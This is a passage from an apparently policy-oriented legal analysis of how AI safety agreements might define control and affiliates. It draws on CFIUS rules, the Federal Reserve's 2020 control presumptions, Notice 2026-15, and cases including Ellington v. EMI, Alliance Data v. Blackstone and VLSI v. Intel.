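Under a further test in the statute, a licence counts if the parties signed or modified it on or after July 4, 2025. The Treasury and the IRS released Notice 2026-15, their first guidance on these rules, on February 12, 2026. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the notice confirms that meeting any one of the licence tests is enough. Cleary Gottlieb's *New U.S. Tax Guidance on Prohibited Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits* explains that if a taxpayer pays a specified foreign entity under a licence signed or modified since July 4, 2025, the licensor has effective control over the taxpayer's facility, and the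 taxpayer is foreign-influenced.

White & Case's *Notice 2026-15* calls this view of licences "draconian". A licensor could hand over all its know-how, keep no right to direct anything and still have "effective control" because of when the licence was signed. The notice gave much less guidance on the other tests. Pillsbury points out that the notice explains in detail how to calculate foreign content but not how to determine effective control.

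The date test makes more sense as a way to forbid new dealings than as a measure of power, because a taxpayer can read the date on a contract and decline to sign it. As a test for a safety duty, it would be too broad for the same reason that a threshold borrowed from sanctions law would be.

The test for missing know-how is the most promising for AI, because it identifies a partner that cannot continue without the developer's help. The developer could make that help conditional on safety testing. Long service agreements suggest similar dependence. Royalties show only that the developer benefits from the partner's sales, and a test based on limits on use could cover almost any licence with safety conditions.

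### Differences between CFIUS and an AI safety rule

CFIUS examines what a foreign investor can do to an American business, and its access category covers technology that passes from the business to the investor. An AI developer that owns a minority stake in a partner may instead send its weights from investor to business. An AI safety rule that copied the access category word for word would not cover that transfer. The rule would have to apply to any company that receives the weights, whether it is above, below or beside the developer in the ownership chain.

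Under the CFIUS rules, a finding of control at first only allows the Committee to review a deal, which may then go ahead unchanged. A definition that covers too many deals at this stage mainly causes the parties delay and legal expense. If an AI safety rule used the same definition to decide who must test models or pay penalties, a developer with a 7 percent stake in a partner and a right to end the partner's contracts could become liable for conduct it had no power to correct. The broad definition would work better for deciding which arrangements a regulator may examine, with a narrower test for liability.

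CFIUS also has the investigators that a control test needs. Under Treasury Department regulations, a lead agency investigates a deal and negotiates and monitors conditions that reduce its risks. Those conditions can extend to an affiliate of either party if the Committee or the lead agency considers the affiliate relevant to the risk. Parties can also notify CFIUS of a deal and learn whether it counts as control, which reduces the uncertainty that users of Rule 405 face.

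A safety agreement between private companies would have none of these mechanisms unless the parties wrote them in. The agreement could require the developer to disclose its ties to a partner, give an outside auditor access to the contracts, and name someone to decide disputed cases before the partner receives any weights. The auditor could inspect an unwilling partner's records only if the partner had consented earlier, so the developer would need to obtain that consent in the licence.

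## The Bank Holding Company Act: percentages combined with controlling influence

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 regulates companies that control American banks. Congress wanted these companies to have enough money and managerial skill to run a bank safely, and wanted to keep commercial businesses from controlling banks. The Federal Reserve Board, which heads the US central bank, decides who has control. The Board has attached percentages to most of the ties that can give an investor influence, whereas CFIUS works from a list of important decisions and a set of examples.

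A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve Board examines it, and it must file regular reports, meet capital and liquidity requirements, support the bank financially and limit its other business activities. An investor that wants a sizeable stake in a bank without these duties needs to know how much influence it can have before the Board treats it as controlling the bank.

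### The three limbs of control

The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), which contains the Board's current rule and its reasons, sets out the Act's definition. One company controls another if it meets any of three tests, or limbs:

1. It owns, controls or has the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of the other company's voting securities.
2. It controls in any manner the election of a majority of the other company's directors.
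3. It directly or indirectly exercises a "controlling influence" over the other company's management or policies, as the Board determines after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

The first limb applies to each class of voting shares separately, so an investor with 25 percent of a small class has control even if that class carries few of the company's votes. Alder, with 15 of Birch's 60 voting shares, would control Birch. Cedar, with the other 45, would also control it because, under the Act, several companies can control the same one even when one of them has a majority. Each owner of a joint venture split equally between two or four companies therefore controls it.

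The original Act had only the first two tests. Congress added the third in 1970 because a company could avoid meeting either one and still have the power to "direct or cause the direction of the management or policies" of a bank. An investor with 24 percent of the votes, for instance, might be by far the largest shareholder and influence the chief executive without choosing most of the board. The quoted words closely match the SEC's definition of control.

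Like Rule 405, the Board's Regulation Y defines an affiliate by control (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Regulation Y*), so these tests also determine which companies are affiliates.

### Fifty years of case-by-case decisions

The Board read "controlling influence" broadly. In its 1977 Patagonia decision, it relied on a court ruling that an investor could have a controlling influence without always getting its way. That ruling interpreted the same phrase in a public utilities law. In *Interamericas Investments* (1997), a federal appeals court wrote that control required only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

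The Act presumes that a company with less than 5 percent of every class of voting securities does not have control. For stakes between 5 and 25 percent, the Board weighed the size of the stake, rival shareholders, board seats, contracts and business dealings. It published a few presumptions in 1971, updated them in 1984 and issued policy statements in 1982 and 2008. But Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve Proposes Significant Revisions to Regulatory Control Rules* (2019) called the area opaque and said the law had developed mainly through staff opinions on individual deals. Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive* quotes Randal Quarles, then the Board's vice chair for supervision, describing the process as "Delphic and hermetic".

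The Board also obtained "passivity commitments" from investors, which in many circumstances barred them from having more than one representative on a bank's board or soliciting other shareholders' votes against management. Many activist investors avoided banks as a result, according to IR Impact's *Fed updates rule on activists taking stakes in banks* (2020). The Board no longer expects to ask for the standard commitments and said it would usually agree to release investors who had already given them.

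### The 2020 tiers

The rule took effect on September 30, 2020, after the Board delayed it for six months because of the pandemic. It replaced much of the case-by-case practice with tiered, rebuttable presumptions, under which the more votes an investor holds, the fewer other ties it may have to the company. CustomsMobile's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* shows that the relevant sections were still in the federal code in February 2026.

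At each level, any one of the ties listed in the table triggers a presumption of control. The table's wording follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021).

| Tie between investor and company | From 5% of any class of votes | From 10% | From 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | 25% or more of directors, or directors who can make or block major decisions | Same | Same, or the chair of the board |
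| Seats on committees that can bind the company | No separate limit | More than 25% of any such committee | Same |
| Contested board elections | No separate limit | Opposing management's nominees with enough candidates to bring the investor's directors to 25% or more | Same |
| Shared officers | Two or more senior managers, or the chief executive | Same | Any senior manager |
| Business dealings, as a share of the company's annual revenues or expenses | 10% or more | 5% or more | 2% or more |
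| Terms of those dealings | No separate limit | Any dealings not on market terms | Same |
| Contractual rights that significantly restrict major decisions | Any | Any | Any |

The Board gave a reason for each kind of tie. A chair can set the agenda, and a committee that can bind the company has nearly the same power as the full board over the matters it decides. Officers run the company from day to day and make recommendations that directors often follow. A customer or supplier that accounts for much of a company's revenue or expenses can use the relationship to influence the company, and an investor that obtains better-than-market terms probably has influence already.

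A director counts as the investor's representative if he or she represents its interests on the board. The rule's examples are people the investor nominated, its current officers, employees and directors, and anyone who held one of those positions in the past two years. A non-voting observer does not count, although the right to appoint one would be enough to bring an investment within CFIUS's access category.

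The two-year period could matter when a developer's staff leave to run a partner company. If the developer held 5 percent of the partner's votes and a quarter of the partner's directors had worked for the developer a year earlier, these rules would generally support a presumption of control. Without the 5 percent stake, the directors' past employment would not create a presumption in this tier.

### How the Board counts votes

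The Federal Reserve calculates an investor's percentage of each class of shares both by number of shares and by number of votes, and uses the higher figure. This stops a company from using shares with extra votes to hide an investor's power.

The rule also counts shares that the investor has a right to acquire through options or convertible securities. If the number of shares could vary, it counts the maximum. It generally ignores options held by others, which is the method that gave the developer 53.8 percent in the earlier example of a partner with 100 issued shares. Exceptions include an investor's right to buy only enough new shares to keep the same percentage.

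Once a company holds 5 percent of a class of voting shares, the Board adds to its total the shares held by its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families. In the earlier example, where a developer holds 30 percent of a partner and a founder holds 20, the Board would count the developer as holding 50 percent if the founder were one of its directors. The Board does not add these individuals' shares when the company itself holds less than 15 percent and they hold at least half, because they are then probably using their own power.

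An agreement can also give an investor control over someone else's shares. If Alder and another Birch shareholder agreed that Alder could decide how the other voted its shares or when it sold them, the Board would normally count those shares as Alder's. The rule exempts common arrangements such as a right of first refusal and a short-term proxy that the shareholder can revoke.

### Restrictive contractual rights

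The last row of the table covers what the rule calls limiting contractual rights. These let an investor significantly restrict a company's discretion over its operations or policies. The examples include rights to restrict or strongly influence:

- new lines of business and large contracts with others
- the hiring, dismissal or pay of senior managers
- mergers, liquidation and sales of assets
- investments and spending
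- dividends and the issue of new debt or junior shares
- the choice of auditor

The rule also lists rights that generally raise no concern about control. An investor may receive the information that ordinary shareholders get, be told of important events, require regular consultation, or block the issue of shares that rank ahead of its own.

The Board is stricter than CFIUS about some vetoes. CFIUS treats a veto over liquidation or the sale of all the company's assets as a harmless protection, but the Board lists restrictions on both as examples of limiting rights. Such a right triggers a presumption of control if the investor also has 5 percent of a class of voting securities. A drafter's list of harmless vetoes will therefore depend on which regime it comes from.

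The list of harmless rights also includes a contractual promise to obey the law. Under this model, an AI developer with 6 percent of a partner could require the partner to comply with every applicable safety statute without triggering a presumption of control. A right to block any release that fails the developer's own tests would probably trigger one, because it restricts the partner beyond what the law requires. A safety rule that used this list would therefore need an exception for safety vetoes, as would one modelled on the CFIUS rules.

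### One contract at three levels of ownership

Suppose Larch, a software company, owns shares in Rowan, a bank. Rowan pays Larch $3 million a year for payment software, at a market price. That is 3 percent of Rowan's total annual expenses of $100 million. The two companies have no other ties.

| Larch's share of Rowan's votes | Share of expenses that triggers the presumption | Contract's share | Result |
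|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 3% | Board presumes Larch does not have control |
| 12% | 5% | 3% | No presumption either way |
| 16% | 2% | 3% | Board presumes Larch has control |

At 16 percent Larch could escape the presumption by cutting the contract below $2 million or selling enough shares to fall below 15 percent.

Larch could also reach the highest tier without buying a share. If it held 6 percent of the votes and one of its directors personally held 10 percent, the Board would treat Larch as holding 16 percent. If Larch instead held 12 percent and Rowan's expenses fell to $60 million, the same $3 million contract would reach the 5 percent limit.

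A presumption alone does not decide the case. If the Board believes Larch has a controlling influence, it sends Larch a preliminary determination. Larch then has 30 days to propose a way to end the control, apply for permission to keep it, or contest the finding with written evidence. For example, Larch might show that Rowan could replace the software within a month and that Larch had never influenced the bank's decisions. If Larch contests the finding and the important facts are in dispute, the Board must hold a hearing or similar proceeding. If Larch does not reply, it loses its right to a hearing.

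### Presumptions outside the tiers

Several presumptions of control do not depend on reaching 5, 10 or 15 percent of the votes. The Board presumes control when an investor holds one-third or more of a company's total equity, even if most of that equity is nonvoting. The Board reasoned that a company listens to a large investor because it may want more capital later, and because other investors may be alarmed if the large investor sells.

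To calculate total equity, the Board multiplies the investor's share of each class of stock by the value that accounting rules assign to that class, adds the results and divides by the company's total equity. Suppose a company has $60 million of common equity and $40 million of non-voting preferred equity, a class that usually has first claim on dividends. An investor with 10 percent of the common shares and 60 percent of the preferred has:

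(0.10 × $60 million + 0.60 × $40 million) ÷ $100 million = 30 percent

The investor's share of total equity is below one-third. If the company then lost $40 million, its common equity would fall to $20 million, and the same holdings would be worth $26 million out of $60 million, or 43 percent. Commenters warned that this would happen at start-ups, which often lose money in their early years. The Board kept the formula but now requires a new calculation only when the investor acquires more equity, so the loss alone would not trigger the presumption.

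The Board can count debt as equity if it works like equity, which stops an investor from staying under the one-third threshold by calling part of its investment a loan. The Board expects to do this only in unusual cases, mainly to prevent evasion.

The Board also presumes control when one company consolidates another in accounts that follow US accounting standards. This presumption relies on the accounting test of power and economic exposure that replaced the 3 percent rule Enron had used. Many commenters objected that accountants wrote the test for other purposes and could change it without the Board's involvement. The Board replied that companies could use their existing accounts to identify who they controlled. An AI regulator could also use consolidation as a first check that requires no new investigation, though the check would depend on the developer's accounts being right.

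Whatever its shareholding, a company is presumed to control another if a management agreement lets it direct or significantly influence the other's general management, overall operations or core business decisions. This is one of the few parts of the rule that could cover an AI developer with no shares in its partner. A licence for model weights would not usually count as a management agreement, even if it contained several vetoes, and the presumption for restrictive rights such as vetoes requires a 5 percent stake.

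The Board presumes that an investment fund's adviser controls the fund if the adviser holds at least 5 percent of a class of voting securities or 25 percent of total equity. An adviser that organised the fund has a year to reduce its stake.

The Board also presumes that an investor does not control a company if it holds less than 10 percent of every class of the company's voting securities and triggers none of these presumptions of control. An investor with between 10 and 25 percent that triggers none of them is not presumed to lack control.

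### Companies recently sold

The rule is stricter for an owner reducing its stake than for a new investor. The Board presumes that a company still controls another if it keeps at least 15 percent of any class of voting securities and, at any time in the past two years, held at least 25 percent of a class or controlled the election of most directors. A new investor with 15 percent and no other ties faces no such presumption.

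The Board relied partly on a 1943 decision about utilities, in which a federal appeals court said that long-standing influence is "not severed instantaneously, sharply and completely". Managers the old owner appointed may still be in charge, and the company may still depend on the old owner's systems.

The presumption does not apply if an unaffiliated person or company holds at least half of every class of voting shares, because that holder can overrule the former owner. Suppose an AI developer owns all of a research company and sells 80 percent of it.

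| Who buys the 80 percent | Developer keeps | Presumption of continuing control? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight unconnected investors, 10% each | 20% | Yes, for two years |
| One unaffiliated company | 20% | No |

If the developer instead kept 14 percent and sold the rest to scattered investors, this presumption would not apply either.

This provision suits spin-outs better than the other tests described so far, because it covers the period when a former subsidiary is most likely to depend on its old owner. ByteDance's 19.9 percent of TikTok's US venture would exceed the 15 percent limit, and no other investor holds half. But the presumption applies only if the former owner controlled the same company before, and the TikTok venture was a new company that took over an existing business. A version for AI would have to treat a company that takes over a research operation as a continuation of the company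 that ran it before.

Two years may also be the wrong period. A spun-out company could still be training models from the developer's weights in the third year, or could have replaced them within six months. The presumption could instead last as long as the company uses weights, code or computing power that the developer supplied.

### Objections from both sides

Banks and investors told the Board that its limits were too low. Some argued that Congress had meant the third limb to cover only "actual control", and that the proposal would discourage investment in banks and by banks, especially in young technology companies. The Board replied that the statute, its history and court decisions supported the way it had long read "controlling influence".

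Commenters particularly criticized the limits on business dealings. One suggested raising the limits from 10, 5 and 2 percent to 50, 33 and 25 percent. Others wanted the Board to drop the figures and presume control only when an investor threatened to end a contract to get what it wanted. The Board kept its figures but dropped a proposal to also measure the dealings against the investor's own revenues and expenses. Commenters had argued that an investor's dependence on a bank gives it a reason to seek influence but no means of getting it. The final rule measures the dealings only against the revenues and expenses of the company in which the investor holds shares.

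This concession is sensible, and it also applies to AI partnerships. A developer that earns most of its income from one partner may want to influence that partner but have little leverage to do so. If the partner needs the developer's computing power to train its next model, however, it will find the developer's demands hard to refuse.

Some commenters wanted an exemption when another shareholder has a larger stake. For example, Larch could hardly direct Rowan if a rival owned 60 percent of the votes. The Board accepted that influence can vary with who else owns shares but refused the exemption because it would complicate the rule. It added that, with the exemption, an investor might trigger a presumption just because another shareholder sold. That second reason is weak, since an investor can also exceed the limits on business dealings without doing anything, as Rowan's falling expenses showed.

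Other commenters thought the proposal too permissive. They said that the old process had worked well, that the new rule might let companies gain more influence over banks without being subject to bank regulation, and that it might concentrate ownership in the industry. At least one wanted the Board to keep its discretion to judge each case on its facts because relationships between companies vary widely. The Board answered that the rule largely followed existing practice and that it did not expect outcomes to change significantly.

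That answer understates some of the changes. Under earlier practice, an investor with more than 10 percent was often limited to one or two directors, whatever the size of the board. It may now have fewer than a quarter of the seats, so it could have three on a board of 13. The Board also decided against presumptions of control for investors who solicit votes on issues other than board elections, or who threaten to sell their shares unless the company does what they want. Both practices had previously raised concerns when an investor held more than 10 percent. IR Impact described the rule as letting activist investors take larger stakes and have more board representation without control.

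### New lines to plan around

The rule lets the Board find control based on "other facts and circumstances" even when no presumption applies, but the Board says in a footnote that it "generally does not expect" to do so. Lawyers can read that footnote as permission to go up to each limit.

Suppose Hazel, an investor, arranges the following ties to a company:

- 14.9 percent of the votes and 33 percent of total equity
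- two of nine directors, one of whom chairs the board
- one senior manager, who is not the chief executive
- contracts on market terms worth 4.9 percent of the company's revenue
- a right to regular consultation, with no veto

None of these triggers a presumption, and the rule does not combine them. Hazel's director sets the agenda, its former employee may run a major division, and the company has reason to please its largest source of capital. Under the old approach, the Board would have considered all of this together. The 1970 amendment was meant to reach investors who stayed just below fixed limits, but the 2020 rule created more fixed limits that they can stay below.

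The arrangement still limits Hazel, which has no veto and cannot choose the chief executive or elect a majority of the board. An investor could keep all of those powers and evade a single 25 percent threshold by selling a few shares. Under the Board's rule, it has to give up some real influence at every tier, so the new lines are harder to exploit than the thresholds in the PetSmart and Sun Capital cases. It is harder to tell how often investors plan around them, because the Board published the rule as a guide to lawful investments, and a stake of 9.9 or 14.9 percent may simply show that an investor followed it.

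The Board says in another footnote that it may still raise concerns about a business relationship with "special qualitative significance", such as one that is hard to replace and necessary for a company's core functions. A licence for model weights could fit that description even if its price were well below 2 percent of the partner's revenue. For AI, this exception would probably matter more than the percentages, so a drafter should put it in the main text as a separate presumption.

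Some uncertainty also remains within the framework. Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) praised the framework as easy to understand but noted that it appeared to raise various interpretive issues. The Board conceded that its definition of a senior manager is "not precise", because it depends on whether a person takes part in major policy decisions rather than on job title.

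### Between a rule and a standard

In Kaplow's terms, a presumption is partly a rule and partly a standard. The authority announces in advance which facts matter, so a company can plan, but the authority can still reach a different conclusion after looking at the whole relationship. This partly answers the objection that nobody can predict how a control test will come out. The presumption also puts the burden of explanation on the company, which has the contracts and knows how the two businesses work together.

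Those advantages depend on the authority being willing to depart from the presumptions in both directions. A company that triggers a presumption can try to prove that it lacks control, which lets the Board correct presumptions that are too broad. The Board will seldom correct presumptions that are too narrow, because a company like Hazel is much less likely to face a hearing. This may be acceptable for bank investments, because the Board can act against unsafe practices at a bank whoever controls it. A regulator whose only authority over a partner company came from the definition of "affiliate" would have no other way to act if the definition missed that company.

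The Board does not expect to reopen arrangements that the Federal Reserve has already reviewed unless they change materially, and it invites companies to ask its staff about doubtful cases. An AI regulator could give companies certainty in the same way, without promising to leave alone every arrangement below the limits. A developer unsure about a partner would disclose the shareholdings, contracts and shared staff that link them and receive a decision on those facts. With only a few developers to supervise, the regulator could probably handle the requests. It would need to publish its decisions, with trade secrets removed, to avoid recreating the private body of staff opinions that the 2020 rule replaced.

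Commenters also disagreed about whether one definition of control should serve several laws. Some asked the Board to extend the new test to the Change in Bank Control Act and to its rules on loans to insiders and dealings with affiliates. Others pointed out that control under the Change in Bank Control Act requires a single notice, while control under the Bank Holding Company Act brings permanent supervision. The Board did not change the other rules because they address different concerns. In August 2026 it proposed a separate overhaul of the insider-lending rules, partly because the growth of passive investment funds had produced results that Congress probably did not foresee, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Proposes Comprehensive Reforms To Rules On Lending To Insiders* (2026).

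An AI safety law could likewise set its presumptions of control at different levels for different duties. A 5 percent stake combined with a licence for model weights might be enough to require a developer to report the partnership, but not enough to make the developer responsible for the partner's testing.

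## Companies formed later, and affiliates that never signed

A definition can state how much ownership or control makes two companies affiliates without saying when that link must exist. It may then be unclear whether a safety agreement that covers an AI developer's affiliates also covers a research company the developer forms or buys a year after signing. The definition may also leave open whether the agreement binds an affiliate that never signed it. A leading New York case addresses the first question, and a leading Delaware case addresses the second. Both cases concern ordinary business contracts, but a court interpreting a safety agreement under either state's law would probably start from the same rules.

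### *Ellington v. EMI Music*

In December 1961 the composer Duke Ellington and members of his family made a contract with music publishers about the copyrights in his songs. The contract defined the publishers as Mills Music, two other named companies, their predecessors, "and any other affiliate of Mills Music, Inc." The family would get half of the net revenue the publishers actually received from publication abroad.

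The foreign royalties came through subpublishers, which published the music in other countries and kept part of the revenue as a fee. In 1961 these firms were usually independent of American publishers. EMI, which succeeded Mills as a party to the contract, later used subpublishers that were its own affiliates. They kept half of the foreign royalties, as the independent firms had done, and EMI split the rest with the family. Ellington's grandson Paul sued, claiming half of the royalties before the subpublishers took their share. The table shows who would receive what from $100 of foreign royalties.

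| Who publishes the music abroad | Independent firm | EMI and its affiliates | Ellington family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subpublisher | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| EMI affiliate, on EMI's reading | $0 | $75 | $25 |
| EMI affiliate, on the grandson's reading | $0 | $50 | $50 |

In *Ellington v EMI Music, Inc*, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled for EMI by five votes to two. Four of the five judges in the majority agreed on the reasoning, which Abdus-Salaam (2014) set out. Under that reasoning, "affiliate" includes only affiliates that existed when the parties signed, unless the contract explicitly shows that they meant to bind future ones. Ellington's contract had no forward-looking language. Another clause confirmed that the affiliates "were and are now" entitled to the original copyrights, which pointed to a group that already existed. The foreign subpublishers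 had never acquired the US copyrights. The court also held that a subpublisher's fee was not revenue that EMI itself had "actually received".

The rule excludes companies bought later as well as companies formed later. The New York City Bar Association's *Comment on the Impact of Ellington v. EMI Music* (2017) notes that EMI had become affiliated with subpublishers that already existed. A developer that signed an agreement covering "its affiliates" and then bought an established AI laboratory could therefore argue that the agreement did not cover the laboratory.

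Judge Smith agreed that EMI should win but rejected the majority's reading. He warned that it "invites parties to create new affiliates" to do what the contract forbids the old ones to do. Someone who says "I have three grandchildren", he wrote, does not mean that the word "grandchildren" excludes any born later. He also gave the example of new EMI affiliates that kept 90 percent of the royalties. Out of $100, EMI would receive $10 and the family $5, which he thought the parties obviously had not intended. He voted for EMI because its royalty statements had disclosed the affiliates' 50 percent share since at least 1994, and nobody had complained until 2008.

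Judge Rivera dissented, joined by the chief judge. She found the word ambiguous, partly because the contract never defined it. EMI was asking the court to dismiss the case before the grandson could gather evidence, but she would have let it continue.

Smith's warning is more serious for a safety agreement than for a royalty contract. The majority could attribute the result in *Ellington* to a change in the music industry that neither side had foreseen. Anyone negotiating with an AI developer can foresee that it will form or buy companies, and the developer chooses when to do so.

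### Wording that looks forward

Two New York trial judges have since reached different results under *Ellington*, according to the New York City Bar Association. In *Korff v. Corbett* (2016), Richard Corbett hired a lawyer, Joseph Korff, to help develop vacant land next to Tampa International Airport. Under their 1990 agreement, Korff was to receive 5 percent, and later 10 percent, of the gross receipts of a company called International Plaza and its "partners or affiliates". Corbett signed for himself and for "all entities in which he has an interest". In 1993 he created a partnership, CSAT, which later received much of the project's revenue. The judge held that Korff had no claim to a share of CSAT's receipts because CSAT had not been a partner or affiliate when the parties signed.

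In *Ciment v. Spantran* (2017), the shareholders' agreement between the founders of a translation company applied to the company and "all business entities owned by" it. Ten years later, one of the company's divisions became a separate business, and a founder claimed minority rights there, including a board seat. The judge refused to apply *Ellington*, reasoning that the phrase must have referred to future entities because the company had owned no others at signing and the founders had expected it to grow. The same argument might work against an AI developer that had no affiliates when it signed, but it would be weak against one that already had several.

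Other judges need not follow either ruling, so a drafter should put the answer in the text. If Ellington's contract had said "any other *present or future* affiliate", the later subpublishers would have been on the publishers' side of the contract. The family would then have had a strong claim to half of what those subpublishers kept, though EMI could still have argued that "net" revenue meant revenue after the subpublishers' fees.

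The word "future" extends coverage to new companies but does not specify when a company stops being covered. A safety agreement could set the start and end of coverage in several ways.

| Companies the agreement covers | Subsidiary formed after signing | Existing subsidiary that the developer later sells |
|---|---|---|
| "its affiliates" | Not covered under *Ellington* | Unclear after the sale |
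| "its present and future affiliates" | Covered | Unclear after the sale |
| "any company that is its affiliate when that company trains or releases a model" | Covered | Not covered after the sale |
| "any company that has been its affiliate at any time since signing" | Covered | Covered after the sale |

The last wording covers the most companies, but it could make the developer responsible for a company it can no longer direct. A time limit, like the two-year limit in the banking presumption for recently sold companies, would reduce that problem.

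Statutes are less likely to cause this problem, because courts usually apply a statutory definition to the facts at the time of the events. In *Dole Food*, for example, the Supreme Court looked at who owned the companies when the plaintiffs sued, not when Congress passed the law.

### *Alliance Data v. Blackstone*

A contract can define affiliates to include companies formed later, but that definition does not make those companies parties to the contract. In May 2007, Alliance Data Systems agreed to be bought for $7.8 billion. The private equity firm Blackstone and one of its funds were behind the purchase, but neither signed the merger agreement. Two companies that Blackstone had formed for the deal signed instead. They had no business of their own, and the court called them both Aladdin.

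Alliance owned a credit card bank, so the sale needed approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Aladdin promised to use its "reasonable best efforts" to get that approval. The OCC was wary of the heavy borrowing common in private equity and wanted the bank's ultimate owner to support the bank. In November 2007, the OCC asked Blackstone for an unlimited commitment to supply the bank with capital and liquidity. It later narrowed this to a $400 million credit facility from Alliance and Aladdin, plus another from Blackstone if they failed to maintain the first. Blackstone's parent company and a dozen of its affiliates would have to sign.

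Alliance offered to cut its price by $400 million to pay for the first facility, and Aladdin offered to pledge that money to support the bank. The OCC still insisted on a commitment from Blackstone. Blackstone refused, and the merger deadline passed in April 2008. Alliance then sued for a $170 million termination fee. The Blackstone fund had guaranteed the fee, but Aladdin owed it only if Aladdin had broken the agreement.

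The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Strine (2009), in *Alliance Data Systems Corporation v. Blackstone Capital Partners V L.P*, began with the ordinary rule that a contract binds only its formal parties. He then rejected Alliance's arguments from three clauses:

1. Aladdin had promised its own best efforts, and Alliance conceded that Aladdin was willing to give the assurances the OCC wanted from it. The next sentence of the same clause dealt with antitrust approval, and there Aladdin promised that it "shall cause" Blackstone to take any action it could. The parties therefore knew how to make Aladdin answer for Blackstone, and had not done so for the bank regulator.
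2. Aladdin had promised to stop Blackstone from taking any action likely to prevent or delay the merger. Refusing to sign a new commitment was a failure to act, so it did not break this promise.
3. Aladdin had stated that it had the corporate power to perform its obligations. That covered only what Aladdin had promised to do, and everyone knew that Blackstone controlled Aladdin and not the other way round.

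Alliance also relied on the implied duty of good faith, which Delaware law reads into every contract. Strine replied that this duty cannot give a party a term it failed to win in negotiations. In *Alliance Data Systems Corp. v. Blackstone Capital Partners* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision the day after the parties submitted the appeal.

An AI developer could use the same structure by having a small subsidiary sign a safety agreement while the parent trained and released the models. The subsidiary could then make every effort to have the models tested and still fail. On Strine's reasoning, neither company would have broken the agreement.

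### Promises to cause compliance

A parent that promises to "cause its subsidiaries to comply" can keep that promise because it can elect their directors and replace those who refuse. If a subsidiary releases an untested model, the other party can sue the parent. A court might also order the parent to use its votes to make the subsidiary comply. The subsidiary itself has promised nothing, but that matters little while the parent controls it.

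A subsidiary can make the same promise about its parent, as Aladdin did for antitrust approval, but it cannot give the parent orders. Its promise works like a guarantee, under which it pays if the parent does not act, and is worth only as much as the subsidiary can pay. Alliance knew that Aladdin had little money, so it obtained a separate guarantee of the fee from the Blackstone fund. For a safety obligation, even a reliable payment is a poor substitute for performance, because it arrives after the parent has released the model.

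An agreement might instead state that it "binds" the developer's parent and sister companies, but this will usually have no effect on a company that has not signed or authorised anyone to sign for it. The other side can avoid this problem by asking the company at the top of the group to sign and to promise that every company it controls, including the developer's sister companies, will comply.

### Common control through one person

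Under Rule 405, companies controlled by the same individual are affiliates of each other. Suppose Elm, an AI developer, has signed a safety agreement that covers its present and future affiliates under a similar definition. Elm's founder holds 60 percent of its votes, then starts a second AI company, Fir, with outside investors and keeps 55 percent of Fir's votes. Elm and Fir are affiliates because the founder controls both, although neither owns shares in the other.

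Common control depends on the founder controlling each company separately.

| Founder's position at Elm | Founder's position at Fir | Are Elm and Fir affiliates? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of votes | 55% of votes | Yes |
| 60% of votes | 20% of votes; one investor holds the other 80% | No |
| Has sold all shares and left | 55% of votes | No |
| 22% of votes, and chief executive with great influence over the board | 55% of votes | Only if the founder controls Elm in fact |

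In the second row, the founder may advise Fir, but the majority investor decides what it does, so Elm and Fir have a common shareholder but no common controller. In the third row, nobody controls both companies, even if Fir's whole research staff once worked at Elm. The last row could lead to a dispute like the one over Musk's control of Tesla.

A group of founders can cause a similar problem. If three people each hold a third of the votes in both companies, none of them controls either company alone. The definition should therefore treat people who act together as a single controller, as the CFIUS rules do for investors even when their arrangement is informal.

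Common control does not create a promise. Alliance argued that Stephen Schwarzman, Blackstone's chief executive, controlled both Aladdin and Blackstone. Strine assumed that Schwarzman could have made Blackstone accept the OCC's terms, but considered this irrelevant because neither he nor Blackstone had any contractual duty to Alliance. Similarly, the founder can order Fir to test a model but has made no promise, and Elm has no power to give that order.

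The founder could sign the safety agreement personally and promise that every company the founder controls, now or in the future, will comply. The promise needs to mention future companies because Corbett signed personally on behalf of all the entities in which he had an interest, and his signature did not cover the partnership he formed three years later. A statute could place the duty on Fir directly, without the founder's signature.

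### Intel's claim to a licence from VLSI

A long patent dispute between the chipmaker Intel and VLSI Technology tests whether a contract can bind a company that became an affiliate later and never signed it. In 2012 Finjan licensed its patents and those of its affiliates to Intel. The licence defined affiliates as any person that "now or hereafter" controls Finjan, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. In July 2020 funds managed by the investment firm Fortress bought Finjan. Fortress-managed funds also own VLSI's parent, according to RPX's *Jury Finds Fortress Controlled VLSI and Finjan* (2025).

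VLSI was already suing Intel for infringing its patents. Intel argued that the purchase of Finjan had made VLSI an affiliate, so the 2012 licence now covered VLSI's patents. VLSI replies that it is not bound by the licence because Finjan granted the licence four years before VLSI was founded, according to Tom's Hardware's *US appeals court restarts $3 billion patent infringement lawsuit against Intel*.

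The trial judge refused to let Intel raise this defence, reasoning that Delaware law does not bind a non-party to a contract. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed that ruling in *VLSI Technology LLC v. Intel Corporation* (2023). It pointed out that *Alliance Data* had described only the "ordinary rule", which has exceptions. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court had also said that contracts may impose obligations on affiliates in certain contexts, citing decisions about companies that a signatory owned or controlled, or later came to own or control. The Federal Circuit thought it might matter whether VLSI was an affiliate when the parties signed, and whether Finjan controlled VLSI or merely had the same controller, but it left both points undecided.

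In May 2025 a Texas jury found that Fortress controls both companies, which may give Intel a way to escape more than $3 billion in verdicts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel Convinces Jury Fortress Runs VLSI in $3 Billion Fight* (2025). The judge left the bench the following year without deciding whether the licence covers VLSI's patents, Law360 reported in *Albright Left Key Issue In Billion-Dollar IP Fight Unanswered*. On December 1, 2026, Lidgett reported in *VLSI-Intel Patent Case In Calif. Paused For WDTX Dispute* (2026) that a California judge had paused a related case for a month because a newly assigned Texas judge must rule on the issue. Two days later, the Federal Circuit upheld the invalidation of patents at the centre of a multibillion-dollar verdict, according to Davis's *Fed. Circ. OKs Ax Of VLSI Patents In High-Stakes Intel Case* (2026), so less money may now depend on the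 Texas ruling.

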